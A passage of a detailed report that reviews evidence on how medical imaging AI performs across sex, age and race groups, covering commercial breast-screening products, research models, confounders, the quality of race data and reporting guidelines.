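A network may also detect a patient's sex or race from the image and use it as a shortcut. If Black patients in the training data have a pneumonia label less often than White patients, the network can reduce its average error by giving every Black patient a lower pneumonia score. It will then miss more of the Black patients who do have pneumonia.

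Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to identify patients' recorded race from images such as chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. The networks did so accurately, and obvious clues such as body size did not explain the result. But a network that can be trained to detect race will not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease.

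In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex well, even at other hospitals, but were much less accurate on race. The team's experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined the internal features that a chest X-ray model computed for 42,884 patients. The features differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons by sex and race.

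*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on CheXzero, a diagnostic model whose developers had not given it patients' demographics. A simple classifier using only the model's internal features identified women with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Three radiologists who looked at the same 480 X-rays identified race barely better than chance. So a diagnostic model can pick up race without anyone intending it to. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might cause the model's unequal errors, but the test does not prove that the model relies on the information.

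Labels that are wrong more often for one group than another can cause a gap in performance and also hide it. Suppose 100 women and 100 men in a training set have a disease, and the radiologists' reports record it in 80 of the women and 90 of the men. A network that learns to copy the reports perfectly will detect the disease in 80% of the women who have it and 90% of the men. If researchers then test the network against reports with the same omissions, it will appear perfect for both sexes.

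Rafferty and Rajan found that labels in public collections are often wrong. They asked two radiologists to review 120 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection. In both collections, software had extracted the labels from doctors' reports. The radiologists agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels overall, and with 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels. In most of the disputed cases, the original report supported the radiologists. One doctor had written that there was nothing "to suggest pneumonia", but the software labelled the image as pneumonia.

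The sample had equal numbers of images for each label, so these percentages do not apply to the collections as a whole. The published agreement figures show that many labels are wrong, but they are not broken down by sex or race. They therefore cannot show whether labels are wrong more often for one group, which a performance gap requires.

### Commercial products

The best evidence on commercial products comes from breast screening in the United States. A false alarm may lead to more scans or a biopsy for a healthy woman, and a missed cancer delays treatment.

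Derek Nguyen and colleagues at Duke University tested an FDA-authorised software product on mammograms from 4,855 women, none of whom developed breast cancer in the following two years, so anything the software flagged was a false alarm. The team selected about 1,300 women from each of the White, Black and Asian groups, and 927 Hispanic women. According to the Radiological Society of North America's announcement, *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024), false alarms were significantly more likely in Black women than in White women and less likely in Asian women. They were also more likely at ages 71 to 80, and less likely at 41 to 50, than at 51 to 60. The announcement gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Because the study included no cancers, it also cannot show whether the software misses more of them in some groups.

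*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) measured both types of error in Lunit INSIGHT DBT, a product that reads three-dimensional mammograms. The study used 163,449 screening examinations from four hospitals in the Emory network. Radiologists had found cancer in 1,368 of these. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of examinations without cancer that the product flagged.

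| Group | Cancers | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 619 | 77% (73–80%) | 7% | 0.92 |
| Black | 653 | 71% (67–74%) | 7% | 0.91 |
| Asian | 61 | 69% (57–81%) | 8% | 0.88 |
| Under 50 | 182 | 71% (64–77%) | 5% | 0.93 |
| 50 to 74 | 998 | 72% (69–75%) | 7% | 0.91 |
| 75 and over | 188 | 81% (76–87%) | 12% | 0.91 |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues conclude that the product's performance was "robust across demographics". This is a fair description of the AUCs, which differ little between the larger groups. But the AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, and a hospital uses only one. At the maker's threshold, the product gave false alarms for 12% of the oldest women's cancer-free examinations and 5% of the youngest women's. With so many examinations, this difference cannot be due to chance.

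The difference in sensitivity between Black and White women is probably real too. A direct test on the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.01 (at most about 0.04 after allowing for rounding), even though the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. Six percentage points among 653 cancers is about 39 cancers. But this is one comparison among many, so it needs confirmation in other patients.

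The small share of Black patients in the training data does not seem to explain that difference. About 85% of the patients whose images Lunit used to train the product were White and 4% were Black, yet the product ranked scans almost as well for Black women (AUC 0.91) as for White women (AUC 0.92).

Both breast studies found more false alarms in older women, which makes that result fairly convincing. Their findings on race differed. The Duke team found more false alarms in Black women than in White women, while the Emory study found a rate of 7% in both groups. A gap in one product or hospital may therefore not appear in another.

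Two features of the Emory study could hide gaps between groups. Its sensitivity figures include only cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so they would not reveal a group in which radiologists and software tend to miss the same cancers. The researchers also excluded 28,784 examinations because the women had no follow-up on record, and women who do not return may differ from those who do. Lunit helped fund the study, and three of its employees are among the authors, but the paper includes a full table of results by group, so anyone can check the conclusion.

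The CAD4TB study of chest X-rays in Lesotho and South Africa found a false-alarm rate 23 points higher in women than in men, a bigger gap than either breast study reports. Women in that study also had more of their disease detected. The oldest women in the Emory study showed the same pattern, which suggests that they too tend to get higher scores.

### Research models

Gaps in research models are often larger, but they are weak evidence about commercial products, because developers of those products usually have different training data and choose a threshold for a particular clinical task.

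Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, a vision-language model that its developers trained on chest X-rays and the doctors' reports on them, without separate disease labels. To look for pneumonia, the model compares an image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and measures which fits better. The team tested it on more than 850,000 images in five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They concentrated on underdiagnosis, in which the model classifies an ill patient as healthy.

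In the Boston collection, the model underdiagnosed women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more often than others. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have fewer false alarms. As with the commercial products, the model seems to score some groups higher than others, so a single threshold produces different error rates in each.

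The researchers checked 48 different X-ray findings in the Spanish collection. The rate of missed findings differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of them, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45. The largest sex gap was 24 points, for multiple nodules (small spots in the lungs). The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes inserted through the neck).

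These extremes may be unreliable because they are based on few images. Only 102 images showed multiple nodules. Yang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points for the gap, but if about half of those images were of women, the margin of error from chance alone would be at least 12 points in either direction. The tracheostomy result is based on 163 images, and few of them can have come from young adults, who made up about 9% of the collection. A tracheostomy tube is also not a disease, and doctors don't need software to find it. The number of findings with a gap is stronger evidence than the size of the largest gap, although small samples inflate that number too.

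Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on disease labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps in the Boston collection, which supplied its training images, while the conventional model generally had smaller gaps in the other four collections. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model with small gaps elsewhere will have small gaps among its own patients.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, argue that sex, age and race may be the wrong groups to check. They used most of a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays to train a model to detect an enlarged heart, and 22,281 to test it. The model's sensitivity was 48% in men and 46% in women, a trivial difference. It was 51% in patients up to about 60 and 45% in older patients.

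The difference by race was larger and was in an unexpected direction. The model missed a smaller share of enlarged hearts in Black patients than in White patients, with a sensitivity of 60% compared with 43%. It also gave Black patients more false alarms, with a specificity of 89% compared with 94%. CheXzero, which also reads chest X-rays, missed more disease in Black patients. Sex gaps vary in direction too. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) reports a gap in women's favour.

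Bissoto and colleagues then had a computer sort the test images into groups without the patients' demographic data. It grouped images that were similar according to a separate AI model and that the heart model had treated similarly. Sensitivity in the resulting 15 groups ranged from 10% to 98%, and accuracy from 61% to 92%. Many of the groups had a recognisable common feature, such as X-rays taken from the side or patients with tubes and wires in the chest, but others had no clear explanation.

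These hidden gaps look far larger than the demographic ones, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the sorting used the heart model's own predictions. One group consisted mostly of images that the model had called positive, so its sensitivity was bound to be high (98%) and its specificity low (2%). The method is still useful for finding images that someone should inspect, including types that nobody thought to label.

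### Disease, scanners and other explanations

A difference between two groups of patients does not prove that the software treats them differently, because one group's disease may be less advanced.

In the Emory breast data, Lunit's product detected 83% of invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, but only 55% of non-invasive ones. If the non-invasive share of cancers were about 21 percentage points higher in Black women than in White women, the six-point gap in sensitivity would appear even if the product detected each type equally well in both groups. Sensitivity was also lower in the densest breasts (62%) than in one of the less dense categories (77%). Researchers can test these explanations by comparing women of different races who have the same type of cancer and similar breast density.

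Cancer was present in 1.3% of examinations of women aged 75 and over, compared with 0.5% of those under 50. Because cancer was more common among the older women, about 8% of those the product flagged had it, close to the 7% among younger women, even though healthy older women were more than twice as likely to be flagged. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect test usually cannot equalise both the share of flagged patients who are ill and the share of healthy patients who are flagged. Deciding which matters more is a medical and ethical choice as well as a technical one.

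How hospitals take images can also differ between groups. On a chest X-ray, the heart looks larger when the beam passes from front to back than from back to front. Bissoto and colleagues tested a model that detected 59% of enlarged hearts on back-to-front images and 46% on front-to-back ones, a much bigger difference than the one between men and women. If hospitals take more front-to-back images of one group, perhaps because its patients are too ill to stand, a difference between views will look like a difference between groups. Bissoto and colleagues argue that apparent sex differences often come from factors such as the view and the presence of tubes or other support devices.

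Scanners and image processing leave traces in images too. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. It was right about 98% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A diagnostic network could learn to use the same traces instead of signs of disease. If one ethnic group mostly attends a hospital with older machines, researchers who pool data from several hospitals could mistake an effect of the scanners for an effect of race.

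The right remedy for a performance gap depends on its cause, even though an innocent cause is no help to a patient whose cancer the product missed. More training images from Black women would do little to close a gap that comes from non-invasive cancers, and a separate threshold for each sex would be a poor solution to a problem with front-to-back X-rays.

### Whether doctors show the same gaps

Doctors also find some patients harder to diagnose, so a hospital needs to know whether software widens existing gaps in diagnosis between patient groups. Comparing doctors and software on the same images is a good way to find out, because the disease, scanners and image quality are then the same for both.

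Yang and colleagues compared the AI model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 chest X-rays from the CheXpert test set. CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists in overall accuracy on three findings, including fluid around the lungs. But its gaps in missed disease between sexes, ages and races were larger than the radiologists' average, especially between White men and Black women.

The sample is too small for firm conclusions about race. Black patients account for about 5% of the full CheXpert collection. If the test set had the same mix, it included roughly 36 X-rays of Black patients, about 15 of them of Black women, and only some of these patients would have had any given disease. The paper reports p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which a sample this small cannot justify. The researchers probably treated each of 1,000 computer-generated resamplings of the same data as new evidence. The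 comparison is a good reason to test more patients, but it does not prove that AI is less fair than radiologists.

A much larger British study found no notable differences between AI and doctors in any group. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from two London screening centres, where two people normally read each scan. It compared the original two readers with a pairing of the first reader and a Google AI system. Some of the researchers worked for Google. When a centre's rules required a further decision, two of the 22 readers recruited for the study examined the scan and decided together.

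The analysis covered 45,602 women, of whom 723 had cancer at that screening or developed it over about the next three years. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without it. Both figures are low because the 723 cases include cancers that doctors found only later, many of which were not visible on the original scan. The researchers then compared screening with and without AI within 29 groups, defined by characteristics such as age, ethnicity, local deprivation, breast density and scanner.

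This design can show whether AI makes results worse for a group, but not whether results are equally good across groups. If AI and doctors both found 60% of cancers in one ethnic group and 40% in another, the difference between AI and doctors would be zero in each group, despite the 20-point gap between the groups. The paper plots sensitivity for every group, but its statistical tests compare AI with doctors.

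The groups were also small, with fewer than 300 women with cancer in 25 of the 29. Among women whose ethnicity was not recorded, sensitivity was 6.0 percentage points lower with AI, but this group had only 83 cancers, and the 95% interval ran from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher. About 9% of the women were Black, which implies roughly 65 cancers if the disease was equally common in all groups. An interval for that many cancers would be around 15 points wide, so the study could easily have missed a difference of five points.

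Human decisions may also have masked differences in the software's own performance. A person still read every scan first, and the final readers overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. Warren and colleagues therefore measured how a screening service performs when it uses AI. That performance is what matters to patients at those two centres, but it does not show how the software would perform with less human checking.

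### A weak systematic review

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, August 2026) is a systematic review of 27 papers on medical imaging AI in the United States. It concludes that some studies found lower accuracy or more underdiagnosis in racial and ethnic minorities, particularly Black and Hispanic patients. This adds little to the individual studies and does little to establish how common these gaps are.

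Going by the review's own descriptions, only about five of the 27 papers measured how accurately imaging AI worked in different patient groups. One of these, the experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues, concerned sex rather than race. Other papers examined waiting times in children's emergency departments, access to prostate scans and software that predicts sepsis. Several were reviews, including van Leeuwen's catalogue of 100 products on sale in Europe.

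The review's selection rules admit narrative reviews and AI that does not use images in one passage, but exclude both in another. The rules also exclude research on children and on tools without FDA clearance, yet the review contains examples of each. To support its claim about racial differences, the review cites Koo and colleagues' breast ultrasound paper, whose title describes validating "non-bias".

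Ojukwu and colleagues do not give an overall estimate because they judged the papers too varied to combine. They also advise readers to interpret the findings cautiously. The review therefore does not independently confirm that commercial radiology products perform worse for minority patients.

### Stereotyped output

Software has a performance gap when it makes more mistakes on real patients from one group than on others. This is different from stereotyped output, where a model associates a group with a disease more strongly than the facts justify, and the two need different tests. The Osaka press release confused them by introducing a review of image-reading software with a warning about stereotypes.

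*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured stereotyped output from two language models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked both models to invent American patients with each of 18 medical conditions. They used ten versions of the request and repeated each 100 times, producing 36,000 short case descriptions. They compared the sex and race of the invented patients with published figures for real ones. For example, if 60% of a model's invented HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the model would overrepresent Black patients by 20 percentage points.

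For the median condition, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. They underrepresented women by 27 and 23 points, respectively. The share of at least one racial group was wrong by more than 20 points for 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

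These results don't measure diagnostic accuracy, because the models invented patients and did not diagnose any. A model might invent too many Black patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and still recognise it equally well in everyone. The exaggeration may also arise because a model asked for one typical patient picks the most common type every time. If 60% of patients with a disease are women, all of the model's examples would then be women, although each answer on its own would be reasonable.

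Stereotypes could still affect diagnosis if a model gives too much weight to a patient's race or sex. To test for this, researchers can give a model the same case several times and change only the stated race and sex. Because the disease, the scan and the correct answer stay the same, any consistent difference must come from the model, which studies of real patient groups cannot establish with the same certainty.

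*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are general-purpose models, not approved radiology products. The researchers took 286 published radiology puzzles, presented each with eight combinations of patient race and sex, and collected 123,552 answers. They found ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups when they used a basic request, and none when they asked the models to reason step by step.

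Accuracy was lower for Black patients in four of the ten significant results, and the researchers describe them as disproportionately affected. With four racial groups, an even spread would give each group two or three of the ten, so four is weak evidence that Black patients fare worst. Some of the ten may also be false positives, because the study made many comparisons. The experiment does suggest that a stated race or sex can change a model's diagnosis, and that the wording of the request may matter.

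## Which patient characteristics to report and why they are missing

Hospitals almost always know a patient's sex and age, so when results by sex or age are missing, it is usually because researchers left them out. Race and ethnicity are harder to report because hospital records often contain the wrong category or none, many countries don't collect the information, and researchers disagree about whether medicine should use it at all.

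### Sex

Sex is a biological category based on anatomy, hormones and genes. Gender covers a person's identity and how they express it. Sex is usually the relevant one for imaging software, because breast tissue and heart size affect how a chest X-ray looks.

Researchers often confuse sex with gender or don't explain where their data came from. Of the 90 NIH-funded eye studies that Ong and colleagues examined, 44 reported sex, but only 12 of those explained how they had assessed it, and none of the 14 that reported gender did. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether a hospital's "sex" field contains the sex on a birth certificate or what a receptionist entered. Ong and colleagues also marked papers down for writing "women" where the NIH prefers "female", which is a much smaller fault.

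In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) found that the documentation for a public collection of heart ultrasound scans from Boston describes the sex field as "genotypical sex" but does not mention any genetic testing.

For most patients these definitions agree, so confusing them should barely affect a comparison between thousands of men and thousands of women. The confusion matters more for transgender and intersex patients. None of the six heart ultrasound collections that Feeney and colleagues examined identifies these patients, so nobody can use those collections to test whether software works for them.

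### Age

Age is easy to record, but a mean age gives little information about which patients were in a test. Two test sets could both have a mean age of 60. In one, all the patients could be between 55 and 65, while in the other, half could be 35 and half 85. Only the second could show how a product performs in very old patients.

Age bands solve this if they are narrow enough. In the Emory breast-screening study, for example, a single band for everyone aged 50 and over would have hidden the higher false-alarm rate in the oldest women.

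Age bands also need to match across studies. The Duke and Emory breast-screening teams divided women into different age bands, so nobody can combine their results by age without going back to the original data. Publishing counts for the same ten-year bands would have avoided this.

### Race and ethnicity

Race is a social category that people assign mainly by ancestry and appearance. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, such as language, religion or customs. In 1997, the American government set a minimum of five official racial categories and a separate question about whether a person is Hispanic. Its March 2024 revision uses a single question for race and ethnicity, lets people choose as many answers as they like and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category. People from that region previously counted as White, so "White" may cover a different mix of patients in old and new test sets.

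Broad categories can hide large differences. American hospitals typically record both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", although South Asians have a higher risk of heart disease. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used 418,000 emergency department visits to test five risk scores, which are formulas that estimate a patient's chance of a bad outcome. They split the usual racial groups into 26 finer ones and found that performance often varied more within a broad group than between broad groups. These scores did not use images, but imaging software could have the same problem.

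However, if researchers split a small group in two, they need roughly twice as many patients in total to detect the same gap. A reasonable compromise is to publish counts for the finer groups, so that others can combine them, and to draw conclusions only about groups large enough to support them.

"Other" is the least useful category because readers can't tell who is in it. Feeney and colleagues checked the hospital records behind one heart ultrasound collection and found that most of its "Other" patients were Asian or had no race on record.

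### How race enters hospital records, and how often it is wrong

A patient's race usually enters the record at registration. Ideally, staff ask or the patient fills in a form, but Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025) report in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* that clerks sometimes guess from a patient's surname or appearance. Staff often find the question awkward, and in one study that Tsalidis and colleagues cite, 28% of respondents were uncomfortable answering it for a clerk. In England, staff may also copy a guess from one record to the next.

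Guesses about a patient's race or ethnicity are more accurate for some groups than for others. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, a 2006 study of US veterans, compared staff observations with what patients later reported about themselves. Staff had correctly identified 98% of White patients and 94% of Black patients, but only 27% to 83% of patients in other minority groups.

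More recent records have similar weaknesses. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) asked 4,333 parents in Michigan for their child's race and compared the answers with the child's medical record. The two matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. Some mismatches were trivial, since one system had 49 racial categories. After the researchers merged the categories into five or six, the match rose to 79% to 88%.

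In the system with the 79% match, more than half of the mismatches occurred because race was missing from either the record or the parent's form. When both listed a race, they agreed for 89% of children.

Records are especially inaccurate for people with more than one racial or ethnic background. In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) found that 27% of families at a children's hospital in Kansas City reported more than one racial or ethnic identity for their child, but only 12% of the records listed more than one.

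The largest comparison of recorded ethnicity with people's own answers is from England. In *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*, Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025) linked four sets of health service records, the largest covering 47.8 million people, to the same people's 2021 census answers. In every set, agreement was at least 96% for White British people and at least 80% for Chinese people, but no more than 75% for people of mixed ethnicity and no more than 6% for Gypsies and Irish Travellers.

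Errors like these usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a product detects a disease in 90% of White patients and 80% of Asian patients, but one in five of the patients recorded as Asian is White. The measured sensitivity for the "Asian" group would be 82%. Errors can also hide a product's failures in a small group. In one Michigan system, parents described 51 children as Middle Eastern, but the hospital had recorded 33 of them as White. If a product failed on all 33, its score for the 1,047 children recorded as White would fall by at most about 3 points.

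Some errors in recording race could create an apparent performance gap between groups where none exists. If staff leave race blank or guess it more often when a patient is too ill to answer, the recorded groups will differ in how ill they are, and a product may perform differently across them for that reason alone.

Walston and colleagues call collecting these data more rigorously "as impractical as it is unhelpful", because patients have a right to keep the information private. Patients do have that right, but few seem to use it when asked properly. Fewer than 5% of the Michigan parents refused to take part, and 93% of the Kansas City families completed the survey. However, these were volunteers who knew why the researchers were asking, and a fifth of the parents in one Michigan system still left the question about Hispanic origin blank. Even so, the results support Tsalidis and colleagues'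 advice to ask patients before the visit, explain why and train staff to ask.

### Countries that do not record race

Better forms would not help where hospitals do not ask patients about characteristics such as ethnicity. Around 2000, only 63% of 141 countries asked about ethnicity in their national census. Japan's census records nationality instead, so it counts a Japanese citizen of Korean descent simply as Japanese. French law prohibits most collection of data on race or ethnic origin. EU data protection law treats such data as sensitive and allows organisations to process them only under specific exceptions. Hospitals that do hold the information may remove it before sharing scans with researchers, to make patients harder to identify.

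Many test sets also come from a single hospital or city where nearly all patients belong to one racial group. Twelve studies in the Osaka review acknowledged this and so count as having reported race, but they include too few patients from other groups for a comparison.

A missing racial breakdown is therefore a reporting failure only if the researchers had the data and left it out. A Japanese team that tests a product on Japanese patients is hardly at fault for not comparing Black and White patients.

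Whatever the reason, a test set that contains nobody from a group cannot show a hospital elsewhere how the product performs in that group. Comparing several single-country studies would not solve this, because the countries differ in more than their patients' race.

A single-country study can still be useful if it states where the patients came from, how the researchers chose them, and whether race is missing because nobody recorded it or because the law prevented it. *The Need for Ethnoracial Equity in Artificial Intelligence for Diabetes Management*, a 2021 review, recommends using categories that readers can compare with local population data. For patients in Osaka or Paris, such categories are more informative than the five American ones.

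### The dispute over race as a variable

Researchers disagree about race partly because they are arguing about two different uses of it. A model can take a patient's race as an input and change its output accordingly. Researchers can also keep race out of the model and use it afterwards to check whether the results were equally good for everyone. Most of the published argument is about using race as an input.

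The economist Manski (2021) argues in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* that risk calculators should include race, because more information about a patient allows more accurate predictions and so better decisions. He says leaving race out would harm patients of all races. Suppose a disease affects 4% of one group and 8% of another group of the same size. A calculator that ignores race estimates everyone's risk at 6%. Doctors relying on that estimate would give the first group a treatment that is worth its side effects only above 5%, and would not give the second group a treatment that is worthwhile only above 7%.

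Including race in risk predictions may bring only a small clinical benefit. HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024) reported that Madison Coots and colleagues compared predictions with and without race for several diseases and found a smaller benefit than expected, partly because most people would get the same treatment decision either way.

Opponents say that race is a poor stand-in for whatever actually affects health. A critic in the magazine Nautilus calls it a "flawed phenotypic signal" that could lead doctors to treat Black and White patients differently when their risks are identical. The best-known example comes from kidney medicine. Until 2021, the standard American formula gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same blood test, partly on the doubtful assumption that Black people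 have more muscle. A higher estimate could delay a patient's placement on the transplant list.

Research on images gives this side some support. *RadDiff* (2026) used software to describe how chest X-rays that a model had confidently classified as coming from White patients differed from those it had confidently classified as coming from Asian patients. The paper concluded that the model's ability to predict race came largely from non-biological factors. However, the model did not necessarily use the differences the software found to tell the two sets apart.

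These objections are much weaker against using race to check results. A product that never receives a patient's recorded race cannot treat the patient differently because of that record, and checking results by a flawed category can still reveal a problem. Tsalidis and colleagues take no side on whether models should use race, but they point out that developers can use it to find disparities after training.

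Some differences in how models perform across racial groups can't be detected without race data. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 133 models on more than 700,000 images, but only two of the hospitals had recorded race. Within each of those two, none of the 117 chest X-ray models showed a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but error rates at the shared threshold differed significantly between the groups. Finding this required calculating sensitivity and false alarm rates separately by race.

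The opponents' warning still applies to how people read such results. A table showing lower sensitivity in Black women could encourage the belief that their bodies are harder to scan, when the real cause might be the type of cancer or an older machine. Critics would often rather measure income, ancestry or exposure to discrimination directly. That would be better where the data exist, but few test sets have them, and dropping race in the meantime would only hide the gap.

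### Reporting when nobody expects a difference

Walston and colleagues recommend reporting demographic data even when researchers expect no difference between groups. They reason that AI does not necessarily learn the same biases as people, so a model may rely on features its makers never considered.

The evidence supports the recommendation, but not quite for the reason Walston and colleagues give. They cite research showing that models can detect sex and race from a scan, but this ability is a poor guide to performance gaps between groups. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built several versions of a diagnostic model from different layers, or processing stages, of the same network. The version using only early layers contained the least information about race but had the largest performance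 gaps.

So nobody can predict a gap from what a model can detect, and the only way to find out is to measure it. Gupta and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but they used one collection of X-rays and measured performance only by AUC.

The argument from unexpected features is also broader than Walston and colleagues need, because if a model might rely on any patient characteristic, researchers would have to report results for all of them. The reason to start with sex, age and race is that researchers have already measured gaps between these groups and that medical care has long been unequal.

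Demographic groups may still miss the biggest problems. Bissoto and colleagues had a computer sort chest X-rays into 15 groups, then checked which known characteristics the X-rays in each group shared. The angle of the X-ray mattered most. Sex had a mild influence on five groups, and only one ethnic category, Pacific Islander, was significantly associated with any group.

Researchers can follow the recommendation for sex and age with almost no extra work, since they already have the data. Reporting race can conflict with privacy. Razieh and colleagues had to hide every count below 10 and round the rest to the nearest 5 to protect people's identities. A hospital that published results for its three American Indian patients with tuberculosis could reveal who they were. Other researchers need small counts like these for a meta-analysis, so hospitals may have to share them privately with whoever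 is combining the studies.

### Characteristics that studies usually leave out

Income, language, disability and skin tone rarely appear in these studies. Fewer than 1% of the FDA summaries that Muralidharan and colleagues audited included socioeconomic information. Hospitals seldom ask patients what they earn, so researchers studying income often use the deprivation level of a patient's neighbourhood instead, as the London breast-screening team did.

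A patient's language can be linked to things that show up on an X-ray, even though language itself does not. One of the 15 groups in Bissoto and colleagues' study had an unusually large share of patients who needed an interpreter. The model detected 37% of the enlarged hearts in that group, compared with 47% overall. Many of those patients also had tubes or other devices in their chests, which are a more likely explanation for the lower detection rate than language.

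Disability could affect results in a similar way, because patients who cannot stand usually have front-to-back X-rays, and the same model did worse on those. Recording whether patients could stand would probably reveal more about this than recording only whether they had a disability.

Body size also deserves more attention. In a group of mostly men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

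Skin tone matters most for software that analyses photographs of skin. X-rays, CT and MRI do not record skin colour, so radiology studies have less reason to report it. Race is a poor substitute for skin tone because skin tone varies widely within every racial group.

### What the available heart scans can test

Researchers can test AI only on the patient groups in their data. Feeney and colleagues examined six public collections of echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) that researchers use to build and test AI. Only three included data on race or ethnicity. In each of those, White patients were the largest group, and American Indians and Pacific Islanders each made up less than 2%. One of the three, from Boston, had about four American Indians among its 4,579 patients.

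The team then tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. They used 599 scans from a different Boston hospital, including 505 of White patients, 43 of Asian patients, 27 of Black patients and 17 of Latino patients. Each model sorted the scans into three levels of severity. The table shows the average accuracy of one model, SAMIL, across the three levels.

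| Group | Scans in the collection | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 505 | 74% | 63–84% |
| Black | 27 | 63% | 0–100% |
| Asian | 43 | 60% | 33–100% |
| Latino | 17 | 89% | 33–100% |

The model scored lower for Black and Asian patients and highest for Latino patients, but the interval for Black patients covers every possible result. Each of the three test sets contains only four or five scans of Black patients, so a single mistake changes the score a lot. The other model, PanEcho, had a perfect AUC of 1 for Latino patients in two of the test sets and an AUC of 0, the worst possible, in the third, which had three scans of Latino patients.

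Only 16 of the 27 scans of Black patients showed any stenosis, far too few to detect a 10-point gap in sensitivity. Stenosis was also more common in scans of White patients (82%) than in scans of Black patients (59%). Even with a larger collection of the same mix, researchers would need to adjust for that imbalance before attributing a difference in results to the model.

Feeney and colleagues followed most of the Osaka review's recommendations. They recovered the patients' sex and race from hospital records and reported the number of patients and the results for each group, but they still could not tell whether either model worked equally well for every group. They recommend deliberately recruiting patients from the smallest groups, because a larger random sample from the same hospitals would add very few of them.

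## What reporting rules require and how the gap could be filled

Guidelines for medical researchers now recommend publishing AI results by patient group, but few journals enforce this. American, European and Japanese regulators can ask makers for such results, yet makers of radiology AI seldom have to publish them. Most of the proposed remedies are easy to apply for sex and age but harder for race, and few have been properly tested.

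Walston and colleagues call current reporting "inadequate for estimating subgroup bias". They are judging how useful the reporting is, so a study can be inadequate in this sense without breaking any rule. Most of the 545 studies in the Osaka review also predate the main guidelines that recommend reporting results by group.

### Guidelines for journal papers

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper should contain. Researchers, journal editors and patients usually agree on the items by voting in several rounds. Authors follow the checklist voluntarily unless a journal requires it.

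*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies that build or test models for estimating a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. Authors should describe their patients, including "any differences across key demographic groups", which is composition reporting. They should also give the model's performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups", which is subgroup performance reporting. The recommendation on subgroups is new since the 2015 version. Another item concerns whether researchers established the true diagnosis in the same way for every group. Reporting this could expose labels that are wrong more often for one group than another. But authors decide which subgroups are "key", and the checklist sets no minimum group size.

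STARD-AI fits many of the Osaka studies more closely because it covers tests of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed it with more than 240 people from different fields and published it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Its requirements for reporting results by group are weaker than TRIPOD+AI's. According to *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors should describe the demographic characteristics of the test set but need to report "algorithmic bias and fairness assessments" only "if undertaken". A team that never compares men with women can therefore comply. In one completed checklist, for a study of AI that analyses sound recordings, the researchers noted where their paper described the patients but left the line on bias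 blank.

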